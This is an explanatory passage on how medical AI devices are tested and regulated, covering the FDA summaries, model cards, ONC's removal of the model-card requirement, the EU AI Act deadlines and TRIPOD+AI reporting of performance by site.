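The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each medical device it authorises. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) covers the summaries of 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Of these summaries, 93 reported no test at more than one site. Only 41 gave the number of test sites, and 12 of those listed one or two.

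These figures count devices tested at several sites, even if the manufacturer published only a pooled score and no separate result for each site. The count is also out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the number of authorised devices at about 1,450. Manufacturers brought most of them to market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.

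### What regulators and journals require

No major American or European rule requires developers to publish a model's performance at each hospital. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* makes nonbinding recommendations on how manufacturers should test such devices and includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose and performance. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists the measures in the draft, which include the AUC, sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and results for subgroups of patients. The FDA has also asked the public how to measure the performance of devices already in use.

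A manufacturer can describe planned updates to a device in advance, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates later without a new application for each. A plan can include changes that differ between clinical sites, so manufacturers can use it to retrain models locally within the law. They have to specify the changes and the tests beforehand, which should limit the risk of a retrained model that nobody has checked.

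Many alert models in health-record software fall outside the FDA's device review. Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required certified software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool supplied by the software's developer, such as the tool's training data and performance. The government guide *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists validity in external and local data among these facts, though developers could mark these entries as unavailable.

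That requirement is about to end. ONC, the federal health-technology office, proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria for certified software and revising seven others, and one of those revisions would drop the whole model-card requirement, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final version removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model-card requirement. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few provisions that start on January 1, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

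According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argued for removing the cards because clinicians rarely opened them and compliance discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into purchase contracts and request them again with every update. A large hospital system may have the bargaining power to insist on this, but a 25-bed hospital probably does not.

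For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act requires data sets that take account of the geographical and functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Developers must monitor their systems after sale, and organisations that use the systems must monitor how they operate. A hospital could reasonably cite these duties when asking a developer for results from similar hospitals, but the Act does not require a separate test at each hospital.

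These duties do not apply until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, under the amendments in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). ICT&amp;health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* confirms that the later date covers medical devices, including radiology tools and diagnostic software. The European Commission may limit the Act's application where medical-device law already has similar requirements, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

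Scientific journals instead use TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for researchers who publish prediction models. It comes closest to requiring results by site. Researchers should state whether and how they measured variation in performance between clusters such as hospitals, and report the results if they did. Researchers who pool data from ten hospitals can therefore satisfy this part of the checklist by stating that they did not compare the hospitals.
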